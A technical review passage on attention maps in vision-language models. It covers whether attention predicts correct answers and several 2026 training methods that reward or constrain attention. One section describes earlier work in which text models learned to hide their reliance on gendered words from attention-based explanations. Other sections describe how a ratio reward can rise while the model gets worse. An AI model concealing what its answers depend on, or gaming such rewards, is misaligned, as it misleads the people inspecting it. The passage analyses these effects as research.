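Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features even though its shape doesn't predict correctness. The two findings are compatible, since an answer may depend on the patches with the most attention and still be wrong. But hiding almost a third of an image lowers accuracy wherever the mask falls, and they don't report results for random masks as a comparison.

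*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations on the same number of questions, the same losses from masking and the same value of 0.725, and it links to the same code. The two papers describe one set of experiments, so the second adds no independent support.

### The right region and the wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues did use marked evidence regions, comparing the attention that visual tokens received inside and outside them for correct and incorrect answers separately. In the deeper layers, the evidence received much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was correct or incorrect. They call it "seeing but not believing" when a model attends to the evidence but still answers incorrectly. In one of their examples, the model attended to the relevant text in a picture but hallucinated a link between "Logitech"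 and "nano receiver", two terms that probably often appear together in its training data.

This means a wrong answer can easily pass a consistency check. Mann and colleagues also found that in a sample of 100 failures by LLaVA-1.5, about 15% had tight attention on the relevant object. For example, the model answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair in the picture, even though it attended to the chair.

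"Seeing" overstates what the maps show. If the cart shrinks to 6 pixels, a model could attend to exactly the right patch and still be unable to make out the cart's colour. Liu, Chen and colleagues' next experiment is more informative because it tests whether the models could have answered from the input they received.

Their method, visual evidence augmentation (VEA), makes a map from the best layers, removes isolated peaks, smooths the result and uses it to darken the rest of the picture. Each pixel becomes

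new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5 e) × old pixel

where e runs from 0 to 1 and is high where the model attended. Pixels with e = 1 keep their full brightness, and those with e = 0 lose half of it. The model then answers again from the altered picture. Darkening the surroundings adds no detail to the target, so when a wrong answer becomes right, the original picture usually contained enough detail to answer correctly.

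Liu, Chen and colleagues tried this on eight models, using questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. The share of exactly correct answers rose for every model, by 3.6 to 11.1 points, with an average of 5.7.

The largest gain came from a model that was tested with another model's attention. Liu, Chen and colleagues had technical problems extracting attention from the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, so they used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to highlight the pictures for them. The improvements show that these four models benefit from a good highlight, but don't show whether their own attention was in the right place. The Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention, still gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

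The paper reports no test with random highlights, so it is also uncertain how much of the gain depends on highlighting the right region. Skipping layer selection lowered performance by 2.4 points and skipping smoothing lowered it by 5.1, so how the highlight looks may matter as much as exactly where it is.

Lv and colleagues looked for the same mismatch between attention and answers in a different task. *SPD-Faith Bench* contains 3,000 pairs of photographs in which they recoloured, moved or removed objects. A model has to compare the pictures to describe the changes correctly, so general knowledge helps little. On pairs with two to five changes, GLM-4.5V, the best of the 12 models, detected a difference 92.5% of the time but scored only 58.3 out of 100 for reasoning that matched the actual changes.

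Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure, using examples that do not show how common each one is. In the first, the attention map misses the changed region and the model seems to guess. In the second, the map marks the right region but the text gives the wrong attribute. A consistency check could catch the first kind but would pass the second.

They call their reasoning score a measure of faithfulness, but it measures only whether the reasoning is true of the pictures.

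For each pair, they also asked once whether the pictures were the same and once whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. Lv and colleagues suggest that models guess when the difference is hard to see. This explanation fits the commercial models better than the open ones, several of which contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs than on easy ones.

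### Hiding the region that the map marks

The most direct test of an attention map is to hide the parts of the image it marks and compare the effect with that of a random mask. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) runs this test on its model, DLR. When DLR writes a sub-question about the image, a separate module, the visual grounder, attends to the image and produces 32 vectors, which the model receives as part of its reasoning.

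DLR scored 83.8% on V*. When Zhu and colleagues masked the regions with the most attention from the grounder, its score fell to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

This is strong evidence that the grounder finds the pixels needed for the answer. It is weaker evidence about ordinary attention maps, because the grounder is an added component that Zhu and colleagues trained with a reward for matching another model's map. The targets in V* are also tiny, so a random mask seldom hits one.

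The test also does not show that the answer depends on the 32 vectors the grounder passes on. The language model receives the full photograph too, and masking the cart hides it from both the model and the grounder. A mask based on any map that located the cart, even one drawn by a person, would do similar damage to the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the vectors, the researchers would have to hide the cart from the grounder alone.

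### Asking the model about strips of the image

*AnswerMap* (2026) avoids attention altogether. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows each one to the model separately, asking whether it contains what the query describes. It then multiplies the probabilities of "yes" for each row and column:

Mᵢⱼ = (probability for row i) × (probability for column j)

If the row with the cart gets 0.9 and the column with the cart gets 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A cell in the same row whose column gets 0.1 scores 0.09. The full map takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for occlusion, an older method that covers one cell at a time and records how much the answer changes. The multiplication causes errors when there are two carts, because the map also gives high scores to the two empty cells where one cart's row crosses the other's column.

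The researchers tested several kinds of map on Qwen3-VL-4B. For the agreement test, they had the model point at an object and measured how highly each map ranked that point, where a score of 0.5 is chance. For the deletion test, they greyed out the eight highest-ranked of 64 cells and recorded how often a correct answer changed, using questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and about objects and their relations (GQA).

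| Map | Agreement with the model's point | TextVQA answers changed (%) | GQA answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, eight strips each way | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Attention traced with gradients | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

A version that combines grids of three and five strips scored 0.853 on agreement. *AnswerMap* concludes that attention fails both tests, and attention did no better than chance on GQA. On TextVQA, though, deleting the regions with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random regions.

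The agreement score for attention is probably too low. The layer described as best scored lower than the last layer, so it must have been chosen by some other criterion. A selection of localising heads was also not tested. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention reached 0.634 and was the strongest alternative to AnswerMap.

By comparison, Liu, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 85.2 (0.852 on the same scale) for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used a different model and questions about text, and they chose layers specifically for agreement with labelled evidence. Attention scores are hard to interpret without these details.

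The agreement test also favours AnswerMap, because AnswerMap works by prompting the model to say where something is, and the test compares the result with the model's answer to much the same question. The deletion test is fairer, and AnswerMap's lead over occlusion on it is small. On the three other models the researchers tried, the two methods were within a point of each other on TextVQA, so AnswerMap's main advantage is that it needs a quarter as many queries as occlusion.

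AnswerMap is more practical than an attention check in two ways. It needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which some companies provide for closed models, and the researchers ran it on GPT-6-sol this way. It can also flag some errors without a marked evidence region. Among Qwen3-VL-4B's claims that an object was present, ranking by the highest value in the map put a true claim above a false one about 83% of the time.

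## How is attention trained, and what does the training change?

An attention map is an unreliable guide to what an answer depends on, but it is convenient for training because a model produces one for every word it writes, without having to draw a box or call a tool. Five groups published methods in 2026 that use attention during reinforcement learning, and all five report higher accuracy than plain GRPO. The gains could come from the model's attention moving to the evidence, from its answers depending more on the evidence, or from a side effect of the extra training signal, like the regularisation that explained HINT's gains.

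### Three ways to use attention

Plain GRPO gives every token in rollout i the same advantage Aᵢ. The simplest way to involve attention is to add an attention score to the reward:

rᵢ = answer score + format score + attention score

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (Ou, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also uses an attention score, but its main method has no answer score.

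The attention score affects only the advantage, so training still makes some texts more likely and others less. If two rollouts for the same photograph and question contain the same words, the model computes the same attention for both, so the reward can only favour one wording over another. For example, it can favour a response that names the cart at once over one that describes the whole street first. Training may also change the attention that accompanies a given wording, but only as a side effect.

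A second approach adds a separate loss on the attention weights:

L = L_RL + λ L_attention

Training can adjust the attention weights even if the words stay the same. EASE, from *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares attention with marked evidence, while RAL, from *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), compares it with the model's own earlier attention.

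The third approach leaves the reward alone and uses attention to decide which tokens deserve more of the credit:

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ + α dᵢ,ₜ

where dᵢ,ₜ is a correction for token t. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, use this one. (They are not the Zheng and colleagues who trained DeepEyes.)

| Method | Where attention enters | Base models | Source of the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1 | Reward | Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B) | Boxes in an existing dataset |
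| SAYO (Ou and colleagues) | Reward | Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B), InternVL3.5-8B | Annotated objects, matched to the question and answer by a program |
| EASE | Loss | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B) | Boxes from grounding models or existing datasets, then checked |
| RAL | Loss | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None |
| VAttnPO | Credit per token | Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B | None, but it needs the correct answer |

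### From attention to saliency

Gong and colleagues wanted to map how much each image patch contributed to a word, which attention weights alone don't show. They use the fact that a transformer's final vector at any position is the sum of the starting vector, the outputs of the feed-forward layers, and the outputs of the attention heads. The model multiplies this final vector by a vector for a candidate next word to get that word's score, or logit, so the score splits into the same three parts.

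The first two parts can't be assigned to particular tokens, but the attention part can, because each head's output is itself a weighted sum over tokens. Leaving aside some normalisation steps, the direct contribution of token p is

cₚ = Σ αₚ (vₚ · u)

where αₚ is a head's attention weight on the token, vₚ is the content the head takes from it, u is the vector for the word, and the sum runs over all heads and layers. The saliency map keeps the contributions of the visual tokens and sets negative ones to zero.

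Suppose a single head produces the word "green" and attends to three patches.

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect on "green" per unit of weight | Contribution | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green cart | 0.10 | +5.0 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blank sky | 0.40 | +0.1 | +0.04 | 0.04 |
| Red awning | 0.20 | −2.0 | −0.40 | 0 |

The cart gets 0.10 / 0.70 = 14% of the attention but 0.50 / 0.54 = 93% of the saliency. The saliency map deals with two weaknesses of raw attention, sinks and the missing sign, but it still omits colour information that reached the answer through another token. Gong and colleagues accept this because the map needs no extra pass through the model, which makes it practical to compute for every rollout.

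### Tracing the image through the reasoning

For the reward, Gong and colleagues want the visual information to reach the answer by way of the written reasoning. They replace the attention weight between a patch and an answer token with

Σ (reasoning token's attention on the patch) × (answer token's attention on the reasoning token)

where the sum runs over the reasoning tokens. If the word "cart" in the reasoning places 0.3 of its attention on the cart and the answer places 0.5 of its attention on that word, this route adds 0.15. Adding up the maps for all answer tokens gives the final map, and the alignment score is

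alignment = saliency inside the evidence box / saliency over the whole image

In the three-patch example, the score would be 0.93. The total reward is this score plus 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format.

Because the score is a ratio, a model could bypass its reasoning, read the colour directly from the photograph, and still get nearly the full reward, as long as the little that flows through the reasoning comes from the right box. If the flow through the reasoning shrinks to a hundredth of its size everywhere, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the score stays at 0.93. Gong and colleagues instead expect a low score in this case, since little would flow along the traced route.

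The traced route is also only an approximation, and Gong and colleagues call it heuristic. The calculation multiplies attention weights from the same layer, but the answer token attends to the reasoning token as it stood before that layer, so it can't yet receive the image information that the reasoning token gets in that layer.

### What Saliency-R1 improved

Training began with a cold start on about 273,000 reasoning examples, followed by GRPO on 8,080 questions with bounding boxes. On the 7B model, the saliency reward raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks by 1.5 points compared with the same GRPO training without it. A version trained on the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6 points of the full method.

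The next table shows what happened to the saliency of the 7B model, in per cent, on test questions from the same dataset.

| Training | Saliency inside the box | Peak inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Cold start | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Cold start, then plain GRPO | 25.3 | 32.6 |
| Cold start, then GRPO with the saliency reward | 30.1 | 38.6 |

The alignment improved, which is unsurprising because the reward measures the quantity in the first column. More than half of the total rise came from the cold start and plain GRPO, which didn't reward saliency. After the full training, 70% of the saliency still lay outside the evidence box.

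Gong and colleagues checked that their map marks pixels that matter by running deletion and insertion tests like those for CAMAL. They scored how likely the model's original output remained, from 0 for a blank picture to 100 for the full one. On captions for everyday photographs, removing 5% of the pixels lowered the score to 71.0 with their map, compared with 84.4 for raw attention and 76.4 for the best alternative. Restoring 15% of the pixels to a blank picture raised the score to 14.4 with their map and 23.5 with a rival method, while raw attention did not raise it.

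The map did well in these tests, but they were run on the untrained 3B model. Once the map becomes a reward, training could raise the alignment score in ways that have little to do with the answer, and the map might become less faithful. The tests would have to be repeated on the trained model to rule this out. Even then, they wouldn't show whether training made the model's answers depend more on the evidence. Two simpler maps, one of them plain attention, gave smaller gains when used as the reward, which suggests that the choice of map matters. But the main ablations don't include a run with random boxes, so they don't show whether the boxes had to be correct.

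### Rewarding attention without rewarding answers

Ou and colleagues use ordinary attention weights from the last layer. They look only at the 30% of generated tokens with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain what to write next, on the theory that this is where it should consult the image. Their reward is

r = tanh(log(a / v))

where a is the average attention per patch inside the target region and v is the average per patch over the whole image. If x is the ratio a / v, this equals (x² − 1) / (x² + 1).

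Suppose again that the cart covers 4 of 256 patches.

| Share of image attention on the cart | Ratio x | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.5 | −0.60 |
| 1.6% | 1 | 0 |
| 3.1% | 2 | 0.60 |
| 7.8% | 5 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 38.4 | 1.00 |

The model receives more than 90% of the maximum reward while 92% of its attention on the image is outside the target region. This may be reasonable, since a model usually needs some context around the target. The maximum reward depends on the target's size. If the target fills half of the image, x can't exceed 2, and the reward can't exceed 0.60.

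The ablation compares training with this reward, with an answer reward, and with both. All versions also had a format reward. The figures are average percentage accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 50.5 |
| Answer reward | 60.9 | 53.3 |
| Attention reward | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Both | 64.3 | 54.1 |
| Attention reward measured on all tokens | 60.5 | 52.7 |

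On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attention reward alone produced a gain of 4.3 points, more than three times the gain from the answer reward, and adding the answer reward contributed only another 0.3. Saliency-R1 reports a similar result. Both results are notable because neither model received any feedback on its answers. Ou and colleagues conclude that current models can already reason well enough but are held back by attending to the wrong parts of the image.

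Part of the difference may arise because attention scores nearly always differ between rollouts, which lets the model learn even from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, as with TreeVGR's box reward. A reward for attending to random regions would have the same effect, so comparing the two rewards would show how much the location matters. The main ablations do not include that run.

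The gains are also strange for a method that improves where a model looks. On V*, which has the smallest targets, the attention reward raised accuracy over the untrained model by only one point, or two questions. The largest gain, from 52.6% to 64.8%, was on We-Math, a set of math problems, although the training data contained no math. Ou and colleagues suggest that the model now reads the diagrams correctly and can apply math skills it already had. But Hu and colleagues report 71.7% on We-Math for Qwen3-VL-8B before any training, so the 52.6% may partly reflect how Ou and colleagues ran the test. The headline average for this model, 65.7%, also doesn't match any of the runs in the ablation.

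The choice of tokens seems to matter a great deal. When the reward covered all tokens instead of only the uncertain ones, most of the gain on Qwen3-VL-8B disappeared. If better attention to the target fully explained the gain, rewarding it on all tokens would probably have helped more than it did.

Ou and colleagues show that attention to the target was higher throughout the response after training, which again is what they rewarded. They also reduced the model's attention to the relevant region on 100 questions about everyday photographs. As they scaled it from normal to half, a tenth and zero, the number of correct answers fell from 14 to 11, 10 and 3. However, the model they tested had not had this training and answered few questions correctly even at normal attention, and they didn't test the effect of reducing attention elsewhere. The experiment suggests that attention to the region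 matters to some answers, but it can't show that the training made it matter more.

### A target for the attention weights

Hu and colleagues train attention directly, with a loss that compares it with a target distribution over the visual tokens, built from evidence boxes. Boxes are often slightly wrong, and objects rarely fill them, so each box becomes a Gaussian that peaks at the centre instead of a uniform distribution over the box. Its standard deviation is a quarter of the box's width horizontally and a quarter of its height vertically. For a cart whose box is 80 pixels wide and 40 high, these are 20 and 10 pixels. The edges of the box are therefore two standard deviations from the centre, and about 91% of the Gaussian's mass is inside the box.

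If a question has several evidence boxes, each hill gets equal weight whatever its size, so a bicycle counts as much as the bus behind it. Finally, Hu and colleagues mix in a small uniform background:

P_target = 0.9 × P_evidence + 0.1 × (1 / number of visual tokens)

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's attention to this target:

Σ P_model log(P_model / P_target)

Suppose the model places 40% of its image attention on one patch of sky, far from the cart, in a picture with 256 visual tokens. The target for that patch is 0.1 / 256 = 0.0004, so the patch alone adds 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.0004), or about 2.8, to the loss. Without the background term in the target, the patch's target would be almost zero and the penalty far larger, so training would strongly discourage any attention to the surroundings.

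This divergence penalizes the model much less for ignoring evidence. If the cart and the bicycle both matter, and the model attends perfectly to the cart but ignores the bicycle, the loss is only about 0.8. Hu and colleagues also tried the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalizes omissions more, but it worked slightly less well.

The loss uses attention from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged over all heads. It depends only on how attention is distributed within the image, so it doesn't train the model to attend more to the image and less to the text. It applies only to rollouts with a correct answer, on the reasoning that a wrong response is a poor example of how to use the evidence. However, a rollout that reached the correct answer, "green", by guessing is also included, and training then moves its attention to the cart.

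### The random-region control for EASE

Hu and colleagues add their loss to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, EASE scored 78.8% on Qwen3-VL-4B, 73.4% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B. These scores are 3.1 to 3.5 points higher than with plain GRPO and 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than with DAPO alone.

This paper reports what happens with wrong regions, which the two groups that used attention as a reward do not. The table gives Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in per cent on V*, a hallucination test and a set of mathematical questions.

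| Training | V* | HallusionBench | MMK12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no attention loss | 87.4 | 71.3 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| EASE | 90.1 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Half of the examples given slightly shifted boxes | 89.3 | 73.5 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| Random boxes | 81.9 | 69.3 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| Boxes moved off the evidence | 82.2 | 68.5 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| Loss applied to wrong answers too | 86.4 | 71.0 | 77.9 | 78.4 |
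| Attention from the last layer | 86.2 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.1 |

Unlike HINT and SCR, EASE did much worse with random boxes, losing 5.6 points and falling well below DAPO, so regularisation can't explain its gains. As with VisFIS, wrong regions can themselves hurt performance, so EASE's 2.2-point gain over DAPO is a better measure of the benefit of correct boxes than the 5.6-point drop.

That benefit depends on how the attention loss is set up. Including wrong answers, or taking attention from the last layer, made the model perform worse than it did with no attention loss. Replacing the smooth hills with hard-edged boxes lowered the average to 79.3%. The last-layer result raises doubts about using that layer, as Ou and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do, although they use the attention differently.

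### Does EASE depend more on the evidence?

On held-out questions, EASE put more of its attention inside the evidence boxes than plain GRPO did, and its attention peaked there more often. Hu and colleagues accept that this alone doesn't show that the model depends on the evidence, so they ran two interventions on 1,000 of these questions. The first masked the evidence in the picture. The second left the picture intact but removed the response tokens' attention to the evidence at the trained layer and spread it over the other patches. Each intervention had a matched control that masked an equally large region, or removed an equal amount of attention, elsewhere. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

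| Condition | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Evidence masked | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Another region masked | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Question without the picture | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Attention to the evidence removed | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Attention to other patches removed | 77.6 | 80.5 |

With the evidence masked, DAPO answered 19.6% of the questions correctly, more than it could from the question alone, so it must have used something from the rest of the picture. EASE answered 10.9% correctly, about the level of guessing from the question. The difference in accuracy between masking the evidence and masking another region was 53.8 points for DAPO and 65.2 for EASE. Of that 11.4-point increase, 8.7 points came from doing worse without the evidence and 2.7 from doing better with it. This is good evidence that EASE's correct answers depend more on the marked regions. Users may not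 always want this, because the surroundings sometimes give a useful hint when the evidence is hard to see.

The second intervention, which removed attention to the evidence, is closer to what the training changed. It lowered EASE's accuracy by 7.9 points and DAPO's by 4.2, while each control lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The answers therefore depend more on attention at this layer after training. But EASE still answered 74.4% of the questions correctly without it, which is nine-tenths of its usual score. The information evidently reaches the answer by other routes, perhaps in other layers, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that the trained layer explains everything. The test questions also have the same kind of annotations as the training data, so it is uncertain how far the extra dependence extends to unfamiliar pictures.

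### Attention as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a model chooses what to do next, which for a language model means the probabilities of the next token. Li and colleagues propose treating attention as a second policy that chooses where to gather information. For each generated token t, they take the last layer's attention over all earlier tokens, both image and text, and average it over the heads. The loss is

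L_attention = average of A × JSD(current attention, old attention)

Here A is the rollout's advantage, and the old attention is the model's attention when it produced the rollout. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2. Training lowers the loss by keeping attention close to the old pattern when the advantage is positive and moving it away when the advantage is negative.

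The comparison with a policy is loose. An ordinary policy update can make a successful token more likely, but this loss can't strengthen a successful attention pattern, because the divergence is already at its minimum when the current and old attention agree. The gradient is zero there, so the loss has no effect until other updates have moved the attention. After that, it pulls attention back toward the old pattern in successful rollouts and pushes it further away in failed ones.

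Suppose a failed rollout placed 30% of its attention on the cart, and an unrelated update has since lowered this to 20%. The loss now pushes the share lower still, even if the rollout failed because it placed too little attention there. If the update had instead raised the share to 40%, the loss would push it higher. The formula has no term for the evidence, so any improvement in alignment would have to come from the pattern of successes and failures over many questions.

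After a cold start on 165,000 examples, RAL beat plain GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of the seven video benchmarks. It scored 73.3% on V*, compared with 68.6% for GRPO, and 86.4% on ChartQA, compared with 81.7%. The paper's text gives different gains for several of these tests, including 5.8 points on V*. In a separate experiment on V*, RAL's advantage grew from 1.6 points to 6.3 as the model received more visual tokens per image, which is consistent with it getting better at finding small details.

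However, GRPO had made the model worse than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six of the eight image benchmarks. The untrained model scored 70.7% on V* and 84.0% on ChartQA, so about half of RAL's advantage over GRPO on each test came from avoiding that damage. A loss that holds attention in place during successful rollouts could well prevent the damage without improving grounding. Li and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of stronger visual grounding, but they did not measure how well the attention matched the evidence or what the answers depended on.

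In a second set of experiments, a larger 32-billion-parameter model served as a teacher. The smaller model wrote a response, both models computed their attention for it, and the loss reduced the difference between the two, which gave the smaller model a specific attention pattern to match. Compared with learning only from the teacher's word probabilities, matching attention raised V* accuracy from 68.1% to 72.3% and improved results on seven of the eight image benchmarks. The teacher's attention may still be wrong, and Li and colleagues didn't check it against evidence regions either.

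### Comparing attention with the known answer

Zheng and colleagues also do without boxes. Their reference comes from showing the model the photograph, the question and the correct answer, which is just an option letter between two tags. They record where the model attends in the image while it processes this answer, averaged over the tokens and over the heads of one middle layer. Then they compare that reference with the attention of every token t in a rollout:

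sₜ = 1 − JSD(attention of token t, reference) / log 2

The similarity sₜ is 1 for identical attention and 0 for no overlap. Zheng and colleagues subtract the rollout's average similarity, so a token gets credit only if its attention is closer to the reference than average. They multiply this difference by a weight that rises from 0.05 at the start of the rollout to 1.95 at the end. Finally, they shrink either the positive or the negative corrections until the two cancel out, which keeps the rollout's average advantage the same.

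Here are the corrections for a response of four tokens, with the published settings.

| Token | Similarity | Relative to average | Correction | Advantage if right (+1) | Advantage if wrong (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.010 | 0.990 | −1.010 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.043 | 0.957 | −1.043 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.015 | 1.015 | −0.985 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.037 | 1.037 | −0.963 |

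Training reinforces tokens 3 and 4 slightly more than the others in a correct response and discourages them slightly less in a wrong one. No gradient passes through the attention itself. As with the attention rewards, training changes only which words become more likely, but it can now treat words in the same response differently.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy over six image benchmarks rose from 71.0% with plain GRPO to 73.5%. The gains were 0.9 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.6 points on InternVL3-8B. The first gain is surprisingly large given how small the corrections are in this example, though they would be larger in responses where the similarity varies more.

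### Shuffling the patches

Before training, Zheng and colleagues checked whether the reference contained useful information. They sampled 1,429 responses to 200 questions from the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B and found that wrong responses were further from the reference than correct ones. They then shuffled the positions of the patches in the reference, which left the attention just as concentrated but moved it to arbitrary parts of the picture. The difference between right and wrong responses almost vanished. The signal therefore depends on where the model attends, whereas the measures that failed to predict correctness in the previous section described only how concentrated its attention was.

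The difference was small to begin with, at about 0.011 towards the end of the responses on a scale that runs to 0.69. On the two other base models, it was even smaller at the layer used, and the confidence intervals included zero. Training also produced smaller gains on those models, as one would expect if the reference distinguished right from wrong less well.

They repeated the shuffle during training, along with several other changes. The figures are average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

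| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 71.0 |
| VAttnPO | 73.5 |
| Patches of the reference shuffled | 70.5 |
| Reference taken from a wrong answer | 68.9 |
| Credits shuffled among the tokens | 70.9 |
| No weighting by position | 72.4 |
| No balancing of positive and negative credit | 70.8 |

The run with shuffled patches is the counterpart of a random-region control, and VAttnPO passes it. Shuffling the reference removed the whole gain over GRPO, which is strong evidence that the positions in the reference matter. It did less harm than random boxes do to EASE, leaving the model only half a point below GRPO. Removing the balancing step also eliminated the gain, so correct positions aren't sufficient.

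Zheng and colleagues never compare the reference with marked evidence. The reference shows where the model looks when it is given the letter of the right answer, and it might be looking at the cart, the neighbouring objects or a sink. In another test on the untrained model, they blocked the written tokens that attended most to the reference's strongest patches. This made the model's original answer much less likely than blocking other tokens did. The test shows that those tokens influenced the answer, but not that the patches did, and there is no such test after training. We have evidence that VAttnPO raises accuracy with a signal that depends on image positions, but we don't know whether the trained model looks at the visual evidence more or relies on it more.

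### Comparing the gains on V*

Four of the five groups tested on V*, and two base models appear repeatedly in their results, so ranking the methods may seem reasonable.

| Base model | Group | Untrained | Plain GRPO | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ou and colleagues | 81.2 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Zheng and colleagues | 81.2 | 83.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Hu and colleagues | 86.4 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
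| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Li and colleagues | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 73.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hu and colleagues | 78.5 | 83.2 | 88.5 |

The gains over plain GRPO range from half a point to about five, or from one to ten of the 191 questions. Scores for plain GRPO on the same base model differ between groups by 11 points in one case and nearly 15 in the other, so different training data and test settings matter more than the attention methods, and only comparisons within a row are fair. Even within a row, part of EASE's gain on the 7B model comes from switching from GRPO to DAPO, which scored 84.3%.

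### Moving attention without changing the answer

Training could in principle improve alignment without changing what information a model uses. Pruthi and colleagues showed this for text models in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020). They penalized models for attending to words that were useful for a task, such as gendered pronouns in biographies from which the model had to predict a person's occupation. Attention to these words fell almost to zero, but accuracy barely changed. The models had found other ways to use the words, for example by passing their information to neighbouring tokens before the attention step. The resulting attention maps misled people into thinking that the model did not rely on gender.

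The result does not carry over directly to grounding rewards. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, the penalty conflicted with the task, so training strongly favoured models that kept using the words without showing it in their attention. A reward for attending to the cart is compatible with answering a question about the cart's colour, and using the visual evidence there may be the best way for a model to earn both rewards. EASE's results support this more hopeful view. Its predictions changed with its attention, improving with correct boxes and worsening with random ones, and masking the evidence affected it more than it affected DAPO.

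On the other hand, a current vision-language model has even more ways to bypass the measured attention than those text models had. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, and EASE, RAL, VAttnPO and SAYO each measure attention in only one of them. Saliency-R1 sums over all the layers but counts only direct contributions. If a question is easy to answer from its wording or the surroundings, the model can score well on attention in the measured layer and still take its answer from elsewhere.

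For Saliency-R1 and SAYO, an experiment that takes little compute could show what kind of change the reward produced. The untrained model would be given the trained model's responses, word for word, and its attention recorded as it processes them. If the untrained model attends to the evidence just as often as the trained model, the reward has mainly taught the model to write different words. If it doesn't, the attention itself has changed, and masking the evidence, with a matched control as in EASE, could then test whether the answers depend on that evidence.

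## Can a reward measure what happens when the evidence is hidden?

Hu and colleagues masked the evidence after training to find out how much EASE's answers depended on it. The same test can be used as a reward during training. A program hides part of the image, reruns the model on the response it just wrote, and records how much the response's probability drops. If "green" is almost as likely with the cart hidden, the answer probably didn't depend on seeing the cart, so the response gets a lower reward. This score comes closer to measuring dependence than box overlap or attention does.

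### Comparing the picture with a damaged copy

The simplest version needs no evidence labels. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, blacked out a random 60% of the image patches. (They are not the groups behind HR-Bench, TreeVGR and VGR.) Their method, PAPO, compares how likely a response is with each version of the picture:

r = probability with the intact image / probability with the masked image

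It then adds a term to the GRPO objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

γ (r − log r − 1)

The part in brackets is 0 when the mask makes no difference. If "green" has a probability of 80% with the intact photograph and 20% with the masked one, r is 4 and the score is 1.6. The weight γ is small, usually 0.01 or 0.02. The term applies to every response, whether the answer is right or wrong.

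PAPO encourages a model to use the image, but not any particular part of it. A response that depends on the awning scores as well as one that depends on the cart. The mask may also fail to hide the evidence. If the cart covers four patches, at least one stays visible 87% of the time, and one patch can be enough to show the cart's colour.

Wang and colleagues also tried masking the patches that a separate vision encoder ranked as most salient, but this worked less well than random masking. They suspect that hiding whole objects teaches the model to attend to every object indiscriminately. The encoder did not take the question as input, so we can infer little from this result about masks aimed at the evidence.

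### A score that rises when the model gets worse

The score has no upper limit, and training can change both probabilities in the ratio. Suppose the probability of "green" stays at 80% for the intact photograph but falls from 20% to 1% for the masked one. The score rises from 1.6 to about 75, although the model reads the intact photograph no better than before.

Wang and colleagues observed a more drastic collapse. With γ at 0.02 and no further safeguard, their 7B model began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated these responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of a model trained with plain GRPO. The effect of the mask also varied about eight times as much from token to token.

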